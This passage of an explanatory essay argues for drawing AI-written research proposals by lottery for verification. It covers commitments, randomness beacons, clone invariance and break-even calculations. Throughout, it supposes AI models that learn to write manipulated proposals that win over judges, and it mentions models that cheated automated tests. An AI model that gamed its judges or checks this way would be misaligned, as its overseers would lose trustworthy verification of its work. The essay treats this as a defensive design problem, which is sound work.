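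A group can also draw a source first and then one of its proposals. Each of the ten sources then gets two slots on average, however many proposals it submits. The United States made a similar change to its lottery for H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers. The old lottery drew from employers' registrations, so a person with several registrations had several chances, as the American Immigration Council's *DHS Changes H-1B Registration Process to Give Noncitizens an Equal Chance* explains. In its last year, 408,891 registrations were for people who had more than one. The government then began drawing people instead of registrations. The number fell to 47,314 in the first year and 7,828 in the second, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Such a large drop suggests that most of the multiple entries had been a response to the old rule. (The lottery now favors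 people with higher wage levels, Faegre Drinker (2026) reports, but multiple employers still don't improve a person's chances.)

The change depended on being able to tell people apart. AILA's *The New Beneficiary-Centric H-1B Registration Process* explains that each person enters under the number of a passport or other travel document. AI systems have no equivalent. If the flooding source entered under ten names, it would hold ten of the 19 names in the draw and again take more than half of the slots. A group therefore has to tie each source to something that is hard to multiply, such as a named researcher or a team with its own computing budget. Within a single laboratory, where one model may write every proposal, the group could first draw a research question and then draw a proposal that addresses it.

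### Copies and maximal lotteries

Merging near-duplicates into a single entry removes the benefit of submitting copies, but it also lets a rival submit a slightly altered copy of a good proposal and take a share of its chance of being drawn. Keeping only the earliest version prevents this.

A selection rule has *clone invariance* if adding copies of one option leaves the chances of all the others unchanged. A uniform draw lacks this property. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a common method for ranking AI models on leaderboards also lacks it, and studies a type of lottery that has it.

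In a *maximal lottery*, judges compare options in pairs. Let w_ij be the number of comparisons in which option *i* beats option *j*, and n_ij the total number of comparisons between them. The margin of *i* over *j* is

M_ij = (w_ij − w_ji) / n_ij.

The lottery gives each option a probability p_i such that

Σ_i p_i·M_ij ≥ 0 for every option *j*.

On average, no option beats the maximal lottery's choice more often than it loses to it. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 80% of comparisons. The maximal lottery gives each option a one-in-three chance. If someone adds nine copies of A, a uniform draw picks a version of A 83% of the time. In the maximal lottery, the ten versions split A's original one-in-three chance, and B and C keep theirs.

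Khalaf and colleagues prove that adding weaker copies does not help either, as long as the copies do no better than the original against any opponent. The proof does not cover a rewritten version that judges prefer to the original, so a model can still benefit by writing 100 versions of an idea and finding one with more appeal.

Maximal lotteries also give no protection against persuasion itself. An option that beats every other in direct comparisons receives all the probability. In the running example, judges would prefer the ten manipulated proposals to the other 190, so the lottery would draw only from those ten. Comparing every pair of the 200 proposals would also take at least 19,900 comparisons. Clone invariance is more useful to a research group as a test of other rules. Before adopting a rule, the group can add copies of one proposal to an old list and check whether the other proposals'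 chances change.

### Faults that every proposal shares

A draw can avoid a fault only if some of the proposals lack it. Suppose one model writes all 200 proposals, and there is a 30% chance that a mistaken assumption ruins every one of them. A random draw of 20 then has a 30% chance of producing nothing useful, and so does any other way of choosing 20. If 10 of the 20 came from a second source with an independent 30% risk, the chance that all 20 were useless would fall to 9%.

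That calculation assumes that the two sources fail independently, which may not be true of two AI models. The nearest evidence comes from a much simpler task, choosing "random" numbers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that when models picked from 1 to 10, 7 was the most common answer in 28 of 33 combinations of model and test condition. Their favorites from 1 to 100 varied more. In all 15 usable comparisons, training models to follow instructions made their choices less even. Similar training might therefore also give models similar blind spots in research, although designing an experiment is a very different task from picking a number.

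Khalaf and colleagues found a related problem in votes comparing chatbots. The ordinary maximal lottery put all of its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model on average, although it did less well in some languages. When they instead chose probabilities to give the worst-off language group the best possible result, the lottery spread across four models from different developers. A research group could likewise reserve some slots for proposals from people and from other developers' models. If one source really is the best, this lowers the average quality of the proposals checked, but it reduces the risk that they all fail together.

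### Fixing the list before the numbers exist

The people who run a draw can also undermine it. Ohio required each county in a recount to count a random 3% of its ballots by hand, and differences in two such samples would lead to a full hand count. During the recount of the 2004 presidential election, workers in the state's most populous county secretly picked ballots that they knew would match, prosecutors said in the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio poll workers convicted*. According to The Vindicator's *Election workers found guilty of rigging recount in 2004*, the workers wanted to avoid a longer and more expensive count, and the prosecutor did not claim that they changed the result. A jury convicted two workers. The court later set a date for a new trial, and the case ended in probation, according to a headline listed in Election Law @ Moritz's *State v. Maiden* (2007).

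Software makes this kind of cheating easier. A program bases its random choices on a starting number called a *seed*. If an organizer wants three particular proposals to be among the 20 drawn from 200, about one seed in 1,150 will produce that result, so the organizer can secretly try a few thousand seeds and announce one that worked. An organizer who already knows the seed can achieve the same thing by reordering the list.

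The list therefore has to be final before anyone can know the random numbers. Colorado's election audits show how to do this. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2023), counties upload their ballot records by the tenth day after the election, along with a *hash* of each file, which is a short code calculated from the file. With a secure method, nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same code. On the thirteenth day, members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die to produce a seed of at least 20 digits. Georgia used 20 ten-sided dice to start its audits in November 2026, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026).

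A laboratory that wants to keep its proposals private can publish only the hash of the list, as a *cryptographic commitment*. The hash does not reveal the proposals, but an auditor who later sees the list can use it to confirm that nobody has altered them. If outsiders might guess the contents and check their guesses against the hash, the laboratory should add a long secret random number to the file before hashing it. In a partial lottery, the file should also include the judges' scores, because anyone who can change a score after the draw can change which proposals win.

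The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, draws ten volunteers each year for the committee that nominates its leaders. Eastlake (2004), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, describes the method. The organizers number the volunteers and calculate a series of large numbers H₁, H₂ and so on from the random input. If *P* volunteers remain, the position of the next one selected is

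(H mod P) + 1,

where "mod" means the remainder after division. Adding or removing one name changes *P* and can change every selection. Eastlake therefore advises leaving doubtful names on the published list and skipping them if they come up.

### Where the random numbers should come from

Eastlake recommends basing the draw on the future results of public lotteries, which nobody running the draw can control. Stock prices have caused trouble because trading can stop and published figures can change format.

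A *randomness beacon* is more convenient. It publishes new random numbers on a fixed schedule, as *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* from NIST, the US standards agency, explains. NIST's beacon posts 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each value includes a timestamp, a digital signature and the hash of the previous value, so even the agency cannot secretly change an old one. NIST still labels the service a prototype, so a group should name a backup source in advance.

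NIST suggests publishing a statement *S* that describes exactly how the draw will work and names a future time. When the beacon posts its value *R* at that time, the seed is

Z = Hash(S ‖ R),

where ‖ means that one follows the other. If *S* includes the hash of the list, the seed depends on both the list and a number that nobody could have known when the list closed. Anyone with access to the list can then repeat the draw.

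Chile's comptroller general has to choose public officials at random for audits, and these selections can lead to accusations of political persecution. According to *Why Me?*, the office developed a pilot program that used a beacon at the University of Chile to make the selections verifiable.

People who distrust a single beacon can combine several sources. Gray, in *Large Scale Secure Sortition Part 1*, gives the example of two soccer captains who distrust each other's coins. Both flip at the same time, and one captain wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If one coin is fair, the result is fair even when the other lands heads 80% of the time, because the chance of a match is

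0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

A laboratory and an outside auditor could produce the random seed for the draw together, with each contributing a number. If one saw the other's number before choosing its own, it could pick the winner, so each should publish a cryptographic commitment to its number before either reveals one. They would also need a rule for what happens if one of them refuses to reveal its number.

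A language model should not supply the random choice. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked three Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, giving each an equal chance, and repeated the request 1,024 times. The models could work out that equal chances were best, but their choices did not follow that rule. With a fair draw, someone attacking one server avoids inspection 75% of the time. An attacker who had learned which server a model inspected least would have avoided inspection 96.6% to 99.9% of the time.

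Changing the instructions does not reliably help. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that one model answered 42 in 78% of requests for a random number from 1 to 100. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of its answers. Asking a model for a seed has the same problem, because *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) found systematic biases in the "random" text of every model it tested. Gu and colleagues found that leading models can choose with the right probabilities when given a random number from outside. An ordinary program does this more reliably, and others can rerun it to check the result.

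### Exceptions after the draw

Once people know the result, someone can argue for changing it. Suppose the group draws 20 proposals from a pool of 100, so each has a 20% chance of selection. If the group redraws once when a favorite is not selected, the favorite's chance rises to 36%. With up to three redraws, it rises to 59%.

Letting judges pick some proposals outside the draw also favors persuasion. Suppose ten of the 100 proposals are manipulated, and judges may give four of the 20 slots to proposals that seem too good to leave to chance. If all four go to manipulated proposals, drawing the other 16 slots from the remaining 96 adds one more on average, for a total of five instead of the two expected if all 20 slots were drawn. Judges who want to support favorites should therefore have a fixed number of slots for them and choose before the draw, as the Volkswagen Foundation's jury did.

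The group may still have to reject a drawn proposal because it is ineligible or its experiment is unsafe. The group should write down the acceptable reasons for rejection before the draw and take any replacement from the next place in the random order, so that nobody can choose which proposal benefits.

If a source knows which proposal is next in line, it can withdraw a selected one to give that proposal the slot. Eastlake (2024) discusses this problem in a draft revision of the committee procedure, where a volunteer could pass their place to a known person by declining to serve. The draft's solution is to choose the replacement in an additional random draw. A research group can use a later beacon value to draw a replacement proposal.

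When unchecked outputs can go into use, someone may persuade the auditors to skip a check. An engineer impatient to release a code change may have a convincing explanation of why it needs no audit, perhaps written by the model that produced the change. The group can make such arguments useless by keeping a selected change out of use until its audit is complete.

Auditors also need a rule for what to do when they find a problem, or they may be tempted to stop early. In Colorado, officials publish in advance the maximum acceptable chance that the audit will miss a wrong result. They keep drawing ballots until they meet that limit or have counted every ballot by hand. But the same rule lets the secretary of state change any audit requirement by order. Emergencies may justify this power, but it weakens an otherwise strict procedure.

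A public record of exceptions makes misuse easier to notice. It should give the reason for each one and the name of the person who approved it. Outsiders can then see whether exceptions are becoming common or keep helping the same source.

### A procedure for a laboratory or funder

1. Decide how many slots to fill by a draw and how many to leave to judges. Set a quota for each source, and list the acceptable reasons for an exception and who may approve one.
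2. Confirm who is behind each source and merge near-duplicates. Reserve some slots for sources that are unlikely to share the same faults.
3. Close submissions, number the eligible proposals and record each one's selection probability.
4. Publish the list or its hash, the program that will run the draw, and the future beacon value or lottery result that will provide the seed. Name a backup in case that source fails.
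5. When the random number appears, run the program once. Publish the seed and the full random order, using only the proposals' numbers if their contents are private.
6. Allow about a week for people with access to the list to repeat the calculation. Accept complaints only about wrong inputs or a program that did not run as promised.
7. Replace an ineligible or unsafe proposal with the next one in the random order. If a source withdraws a proposal, use a later random number to draw the replacement.
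8. Verify every selected proposal, and publish all exceptions along with the results.

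## When a lottery does better than ranking

A lottery misses some good proposals that ranking would have found. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many manipulated proposals are at the top of the ranking and how well the judges can distinguish among the honest ones. The running example, with 200 proposals and 20 slots, roughly illustrates this tradeoff using assumed success rates.

### A break-even calculation

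Call a proposal good if it would pass verification. Suppose 60% of the highest-ranked honest proposals are good, compared with 35% of the honest ones in the top half and 20% of all honest ones. Another *m* proposals are manipulated. They all have top scores, and none of them is good. Ranking gives them *m* of the 20 slots, so it finds

0.6(20 − m)

good proposals. A uniform draw from the top 100 finds, on average,

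20 × 0.35 × (100 − m)/100 = 7 − 0.07m.

Without manipulation, ranking selects 12 good proposals and the draw selects seven, five fewer. Each manipulated proposal reduces ranking's total by 0.6 but the draw's by only 0.07, so the two methods are equal when *m* reaches 5/0.53, or about 9.4. With the ten manipulated proposals in the original example, ranking selects 6.0 good proposals and the draw selects 6.3, a very small gain. A uniform draw from all 200 proposals selects only 3.8 good ones.

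A lottery does better when it draws from a smaller pool. Suppose half of the honest proposals in the top 40 are good. If m of the 40 are manipulated, a draw from them selects 10 − 0.25m good proposals on average, which is more than ranking selects once m exceeds about 5.7. The table shows the average number of good proposals that each rule selects.

| Manipulated proposals | Ranking | Draw from top 40 | Draw from top 100 | Draw from all 200 |
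|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| 16 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 3.6 |

A real group would not know *m*, but in this example it needs only an estimate of its average. Suppose the group thinks that a new model either has not learned to persuade the judges at all or has learned to take all 20 top places. The draw from the top 40 finds more good proposals on average than ranking does if the chance of the second case is above 29%. A group that must avoid a round with no good proposals should switch to the draw at a lower chance than that.

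The break-even point also depends on the judges' accuracy. If a share *a* of the highest-ranked honest proposals is good, and a share *h* of the honest ones in the top half, ranking and the draw from the top 100 are equal when

m = 20(a − h) / (a − 0.2h).

The table applies this to judges of different skill, still assuming that 20% of honest proposals are good.

| Good among the highest-ranked honest proposals | Good among honest proposals in the top half | Break-even number of manipulated proposals |
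|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 13.0 |
| 80% | 38% | 11.6 |
| 60% | 35% | 9.4 |
| 40% | 28% | 7.0 |
| 30% | 25% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 20% | 0 |

Even judges who rank honest proposals perfectly do worse than the draw once manipulated proposals take more than 13 of the 20 top places. When judges have little skill, replacing their ranking with a draw sacrifices little. Si and colleagues found that reviewers' scores for research ideas mostly correlated only weakly with the scores given after the ideas were tested, which suggests that some real judges belong near the bottom of the table.

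Ranking has a greater advantage when good proposals are rare. If only 10% of honest proposals were good and the judges ranked them perfectly, the break-even point would rise to about 17. The calculation treats all good proposals as equally valuable, but if one were worth more than all the others combined and the judges ranked it first, a draw from the top 100 would miss it 80% of the time.

### Keeping out good reasons along with bad ones

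This calculation quantifies an argument that Peter Stone made in *The Luck of the Draw*, a book on lotteries. A lottery excludes every reason for preferring one option to another, whether good or bad. Stone calls this the "sanitizing effect," according to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. His test is whether the bad reasons a lottery excludes outweigh the good ones. In the example, the judges' good reasons add five good proposals per round, and their bad reasons remove 0.53 of a good proposal for each manipulated one.

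A partial lottery lets a group apply this test to each part of a decision separately. The group uses the judges' reasons to decide which proposals enter the pool, then ignores those reasons and picks from the pool at random.

The reviewer objects that Stone combines two requirements, avoiding partiality and giving everyone an equal chance. The philosopher Matt Cavanagh had already argued that a procedure can meet one without meeting the other. Grant applicants may care about both, but an AI proposal has no claim to an equal chance. A group choosing among AI proposals can therefore use unequal odds, or even a fixed rule, as long as persuasion does not affect the result.

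### When a caught liar loses everything

*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) shows when a fixed rule is the best way to award a single prize that several applicants want. Each applicant knows how much good they would do with the prize and will claim anything to get it. The giver cannot charge for the prize but can pay for a check that reveals an applicant's true value. An applicant caught lying gets nothing.

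Ben-Porath and colleagues explain their solution by improving a simple rule in steps.

1. If the highest claim wins, everyone makes the highest possible claim.
2. If the giver checks the highest claim before awarding the prize, lying no longer helps.
3. When every claim is below the cost of a check, checking is a waste. The giver can skip it and draw a winner at random.
4. Naming that winner in advance is better than drawing one. If nobody else makes a claim above the cost of a check, this favored applicant wins whatever they say, so the giver does not need to check them even if their own claim is high.

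In the last step, replacing a draw with a fixed choice saves checks. The best rule gives the prize to the favored applicant unchecked unless somebody else's claim, minus the cost of checking it, exceeds a threshold. In that case, the giver checks whoever has the highest claim after subtracting the cost, and awards the prize if the claim is true. For a favored applicant with value *t* and checking cost *c*, the threshold is t* − c, where t* satisfies

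E(t) = E(max{t, t*}) − c.

The left side is the expected value of giving the favored applicant the prize unchecked. The right side is the giver's expected payoff from checking when the best rival is exactly at the threshold. For example, if every applicant's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and a check lowers the giver's payoff by 0.08, then t* is 0.4, so the favored applicant wins unchecked unless someone else claims more than 0.4.

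Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that every optimal rule is essentially either a rule of this kind or a random mixture of equally good ones. A giver with two equally suitable favorites can toss a coin between them, but this does not improve the result.

### When a caught liar keeps something

*Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) models a giver who learns the winner's true value only after awarding the prize, and can then take away only a share *s* of what the prize is worth to the winner. If the highest claim wins, this limited penalty doesn't stop applicants with low values from exaggerating, because keeping part of a prize is better than having almost no chance of one. Others respond by exaggerating too, until everyone makes the same claim and the winner is effectively random.

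To make honesty worthwhile, the giver must leave applicants with low values a real chance:

chance for a low value ≥ (1 − s) × chance for the highest value.

When there are enough applicants, an optimal rule shortlists everyone who claims to be above a threshold, adds some of the others at random, and draws the winner from the shortlist. Suppose the penalty takes away 75% of the prize, and values are again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The threshold is then two-thirds, and an applicant below it is a quarter as likely to win as one above it. The winner's average value is 0.67, compared with 0.5 under a uniform draw.

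Three applicants are enough to reach that average in this example, and adding more does not raise it. This suggests that having a model write thousands more proposals may not be enough to find better ones. With very few applicants, the best rule picks the highest claim but treats all claims above an upper limit as equal to each other, and likewise all claims below a lower limit.

The main difference between the two models is how much a caught liar keeps. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk note that the timing of the check does not set them apart, since the models would be equivalent if the giver in theirs could always take back the whole prize and had to pay for checks.

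Which model fits AI proposals depends on what the prize is. If the prize is adoption, and a group adopts only proposals that pass verification, a proposal that fails never receives the prize, as in the model of Ben-Porath and colleagues. But a slot for an experiment is also a prize, and the group cannot take it back once it has run the experiment. If developers reward an AI when judges select its proposal, the AI has already benefited by the time the proposal fails the check, and a later penalty may be small. The limited-penalty model therefore fits the allocation of slots better. Developers could instead reward only proposals that pass verification, which would reduce the need for a lottery. However, with 20 checks for 200 proposals, 180 proposals would then provide no such feedback for training.

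Both models also assume that applicants know their own value and compete independently. An AI may be unable to predict whether its idea works, and 200 proposals from one AI do not really compete with each other.

### More prizes than checks

A lottery can also be useful when some outputs are used unchecked. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2024) studies cases where there are more prizes than checks, such as when a government has more work permits to issue than applicants it can investigate. Suppose there are 50 permits and 20 checks. The government could check the 20 applicants with the highest claims, give permits to those who told the truth, and draw lots among the unchecked applicants for the remaining permits. Exaggerating could help an applicant only by getting them into the top 20, where they would certainly be checked.

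This rule deters lying more strongly than necessary, so Erlanson and Kleiner's best rule sometimes awards more than 20 permits on merit. Some of these winners are not checked, which makes lying more attractive. The lottery for the remaining permits must then give applicants with low values as good a chance as they would get by lying. This works only if applicants do not know how many strong rivals they have, because an applicant who expected no permits to be left for the lottery would lie. If a single model wrote every proposal, it might well have this information.

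Randomizing has no benefit when applicants arrive one at a time, at least in the model in *Optimal Sequential Assignment with Capacity Constrained Verification* (Taori, 2026). While the remaining prizes outnumber the remaining checks, the giver can award the next prize unchecked, check the applicant if their claim exceeds a threshold, or choose between these options at random. All three do equally well, because an unchecked award may go to a poor applicant but saves a check for later, and the two effects cancel exactly. Once there are as many checks as prizes, saving a check has no value, and using the threshold is strictly better than the other two options.

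A fixed rule can make persuasion useless. *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022) finds that a giver who wants a robust guarantee can choose the applicant with the highest expected value, and that this also holds in models like Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's. For a laboratory, this could mean giving every slot to the source with the best record, whatever the new proposals claim. But the laboratory would still need a way to choose among that source's proposals.

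### Whether a fixed rule can always do better

Some writers doubt that randomness ever improves a decision. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes's view that for every randomized method there is a nonrandomized one that works better but takes more thought. The basic argument is that a draw's expected value is an average of the values of its options, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it:

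Σ p_i·v_i ≤ max v_i.

Here v_i is the expected value of option *i* and p_i is its chance of selection. *Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2021) describes a persuasive argument from standard decision theory that allows random choice essentially only to break ties. *On the normative status of mixed strategies* (Zollman, 2020) examines several ways to justify choosing at random and concludes that the practice is hard to make sense of without accepting some difficult consequences.

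In the running example, if the group knew that the top ten proposals were manipulated, it could skip them and verify those ranked 11 to 30. It would find 12 good proposals, almost twice as many as with the draw from the top 100. But if the developers keep rewarding the model when its proposals are selected, it may learn to make its ten manipulated proposals slightly less impressive, so that they rank 11 to 20. They would then take half of the slots again, and the group would also skip the ten best honest proposals. Under the draw from the top 100, manipulated proposals take two slots on average wherever they rank in the pool.

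Yudkowsky accepts an exception of this kind. Someone playing rock-paper-scissors against a smarter opponent who knows their method should choose at random. They will win only a third of the time, but the opponent will have no pattern to exploit.

Yudkowsky's main example is a method for combining yes-or-no predictions from *n* experts. It gives each expert a weight, follows the side with more total weight, and halves the weight of every expert who was wrong. If the best expert makes *b* mistakes, the method makes at most 2.41(*b* + log₂ *n*) mistakes. A randomized version chooses each side with a probability proportional to its total weight, and makes at most 1.39*b* + 2 ln *n* mistakes on average. With 16 experts and a best expert who makes ten mistakes, the limit is about 34 for the original method and 19 for the randomized version.

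Yudkowsky argues that the randomized version has a better guarantee only because the proof assumes a worst-case adversary that can predict the fixed method's choices but not the random ones. That advantage would disappear if the adversary knew the random numbers in advance. He expects the fixed version to make fewer mistakes on ordinary problems, where no adversary is working against it.

The same reasoning supports ranking when nobody is gaming the judges. It stops supporting ranking whenever a model adapts to the selection rule faster than the group can change it. The model doesn't have to be superhuman to do this, since ordinary training on past selections could be enough.

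Jaynes's point that the better nonrandom method takes more thought also applies here. A better fixed rule may exist, but to find it the group would have to identify the manipulated proposals, which its judges cannot do. *Why Be Random?* similarly finds a deep connection between randomization and limited memory. A decision-maker with limited resources can therefore have a reason to randomize that an ideal one would lack.

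### Other ways to spend the same budget

A group could instead give up some slots for better judging. Suppose better judging uses the resources of four slots, leaving 16. With ten manipulated proposals, the draw from the top 40 finds 7.5 good proposals on average using all 20 slots. Ranking with 16 slots matches this only if the better judges expose about two-thirds of the manipulated proposals, or just under half to match the draw from the top 100. An AI critic that reliably found hidden flaws could easily be worth the four slots, at least until models adapted to it.

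Adding judges of the same kind would help less. *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* (Avin, 2018) compares reviewers to rulers. Averaging many measurements reduces random error, but it does not help if every ruler has the same wrong markings. Avin also describes an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues suggesting that reviewers become more biased, but not more erratic, as a proposal gets further from what they know. Matching proposals to reviewers who know the subject better may therefore be a better use of money than enlarging panels.

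Shorter proposals would save judging time and leave less room for persuasion. Avin describes a 2012 Australian funding round in which proposals were typically 80 to 120 pages long and together took an estimated 550 working years to write. Researchers who surveyed the applicants found no link between spending more time on a proposal and winning. They hypothesized, but did not show from their data, that extra information makes reviewers more accurate up to a point and less accurate after that.

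Machine-checkable formats, where available, could do much better than any lottery. If a required format excluded nine of the ten manipulated proposals and every honest author could meet it, ranking would yield 0.6 × 19 = 11.4 good proposals, almost as many as with no manipulation. But the format has to test what matters, unlike the quick programming test that Li and colleagues' models learned to cheat. A strict format also excludes good ideas that nobody can yet express in it.

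Undisclosed criteria can work much like a lottery. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk point out that a vague or irrelevant criterion affects applicants the same way a random draw does, as long as they cannot predict how it will apply to them. They mention stories on job forums about personnel departments that throw away every fifth application. A secret criterion can also be relevant, such as whether a proposal explains what result would prove it wrong. A relevant criterion uses some of the judges' knowledge, which a random draw within the pool ignores.

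A group that ranks proposals by a secret criterion reveals information about that criterion through its selections. If the group might be using any of 1,000 criteria and each decision ruled out half of those remaining, ten decisions would identify the right one. Real decisions would usually reveal less, but a model trained on thousands of them could still learn the criterion. A lottery doesn't rely on a secret criterion, so the group can publish the odds.

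A group could combine a lottery with ranking by publishing several relevant criteria and randomly drawing the one to rank by after submissions close. A model that could fake only one of five criteria would benefit in a fifth of the rounds, but the draw would not help against a model that could fake all five.

### How to test a lottery directly

To test directly whether a lottery does better than ranking, researchers would train two copies of the same model to write proposals for the same judges. One copy would earn rewards when ranking selected its proposals, and the other when a lottery did. Researchers would then verify the selected proposals and compare how many from each copy were good, both early in training and after the models had learned to persuade.

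Related experiments cover only parts of this. Khalaf and colleagues tested softer selection, but on models that had not learned to persuade their scorers. In Li and colleagues' audit experiments, the models learned to cheat automated tests rather than to persuade judges.

In the break-even example with ten manipulated proposals, 30% of the proposals that ranking selects are good, compared with 37.5% of those drawn from the top 40. The test would need about 620 checks for each rule, or 31 rounds of 20, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It would need about 15,000 checks for each rule to detect the smaller difference between ranking and a draw from the top 100, where 31.5% are good. Researchers would also have to repeat the training several times.

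Using mathematics problems with known answers would make such a test affordable. The judges would see only the written solutions, and a program would check each final answer against the correct one. The results might not carry over to research plans, but they would show whether a lottery makes a model less persuasive or only limits how many slots the model wins through persuasion.
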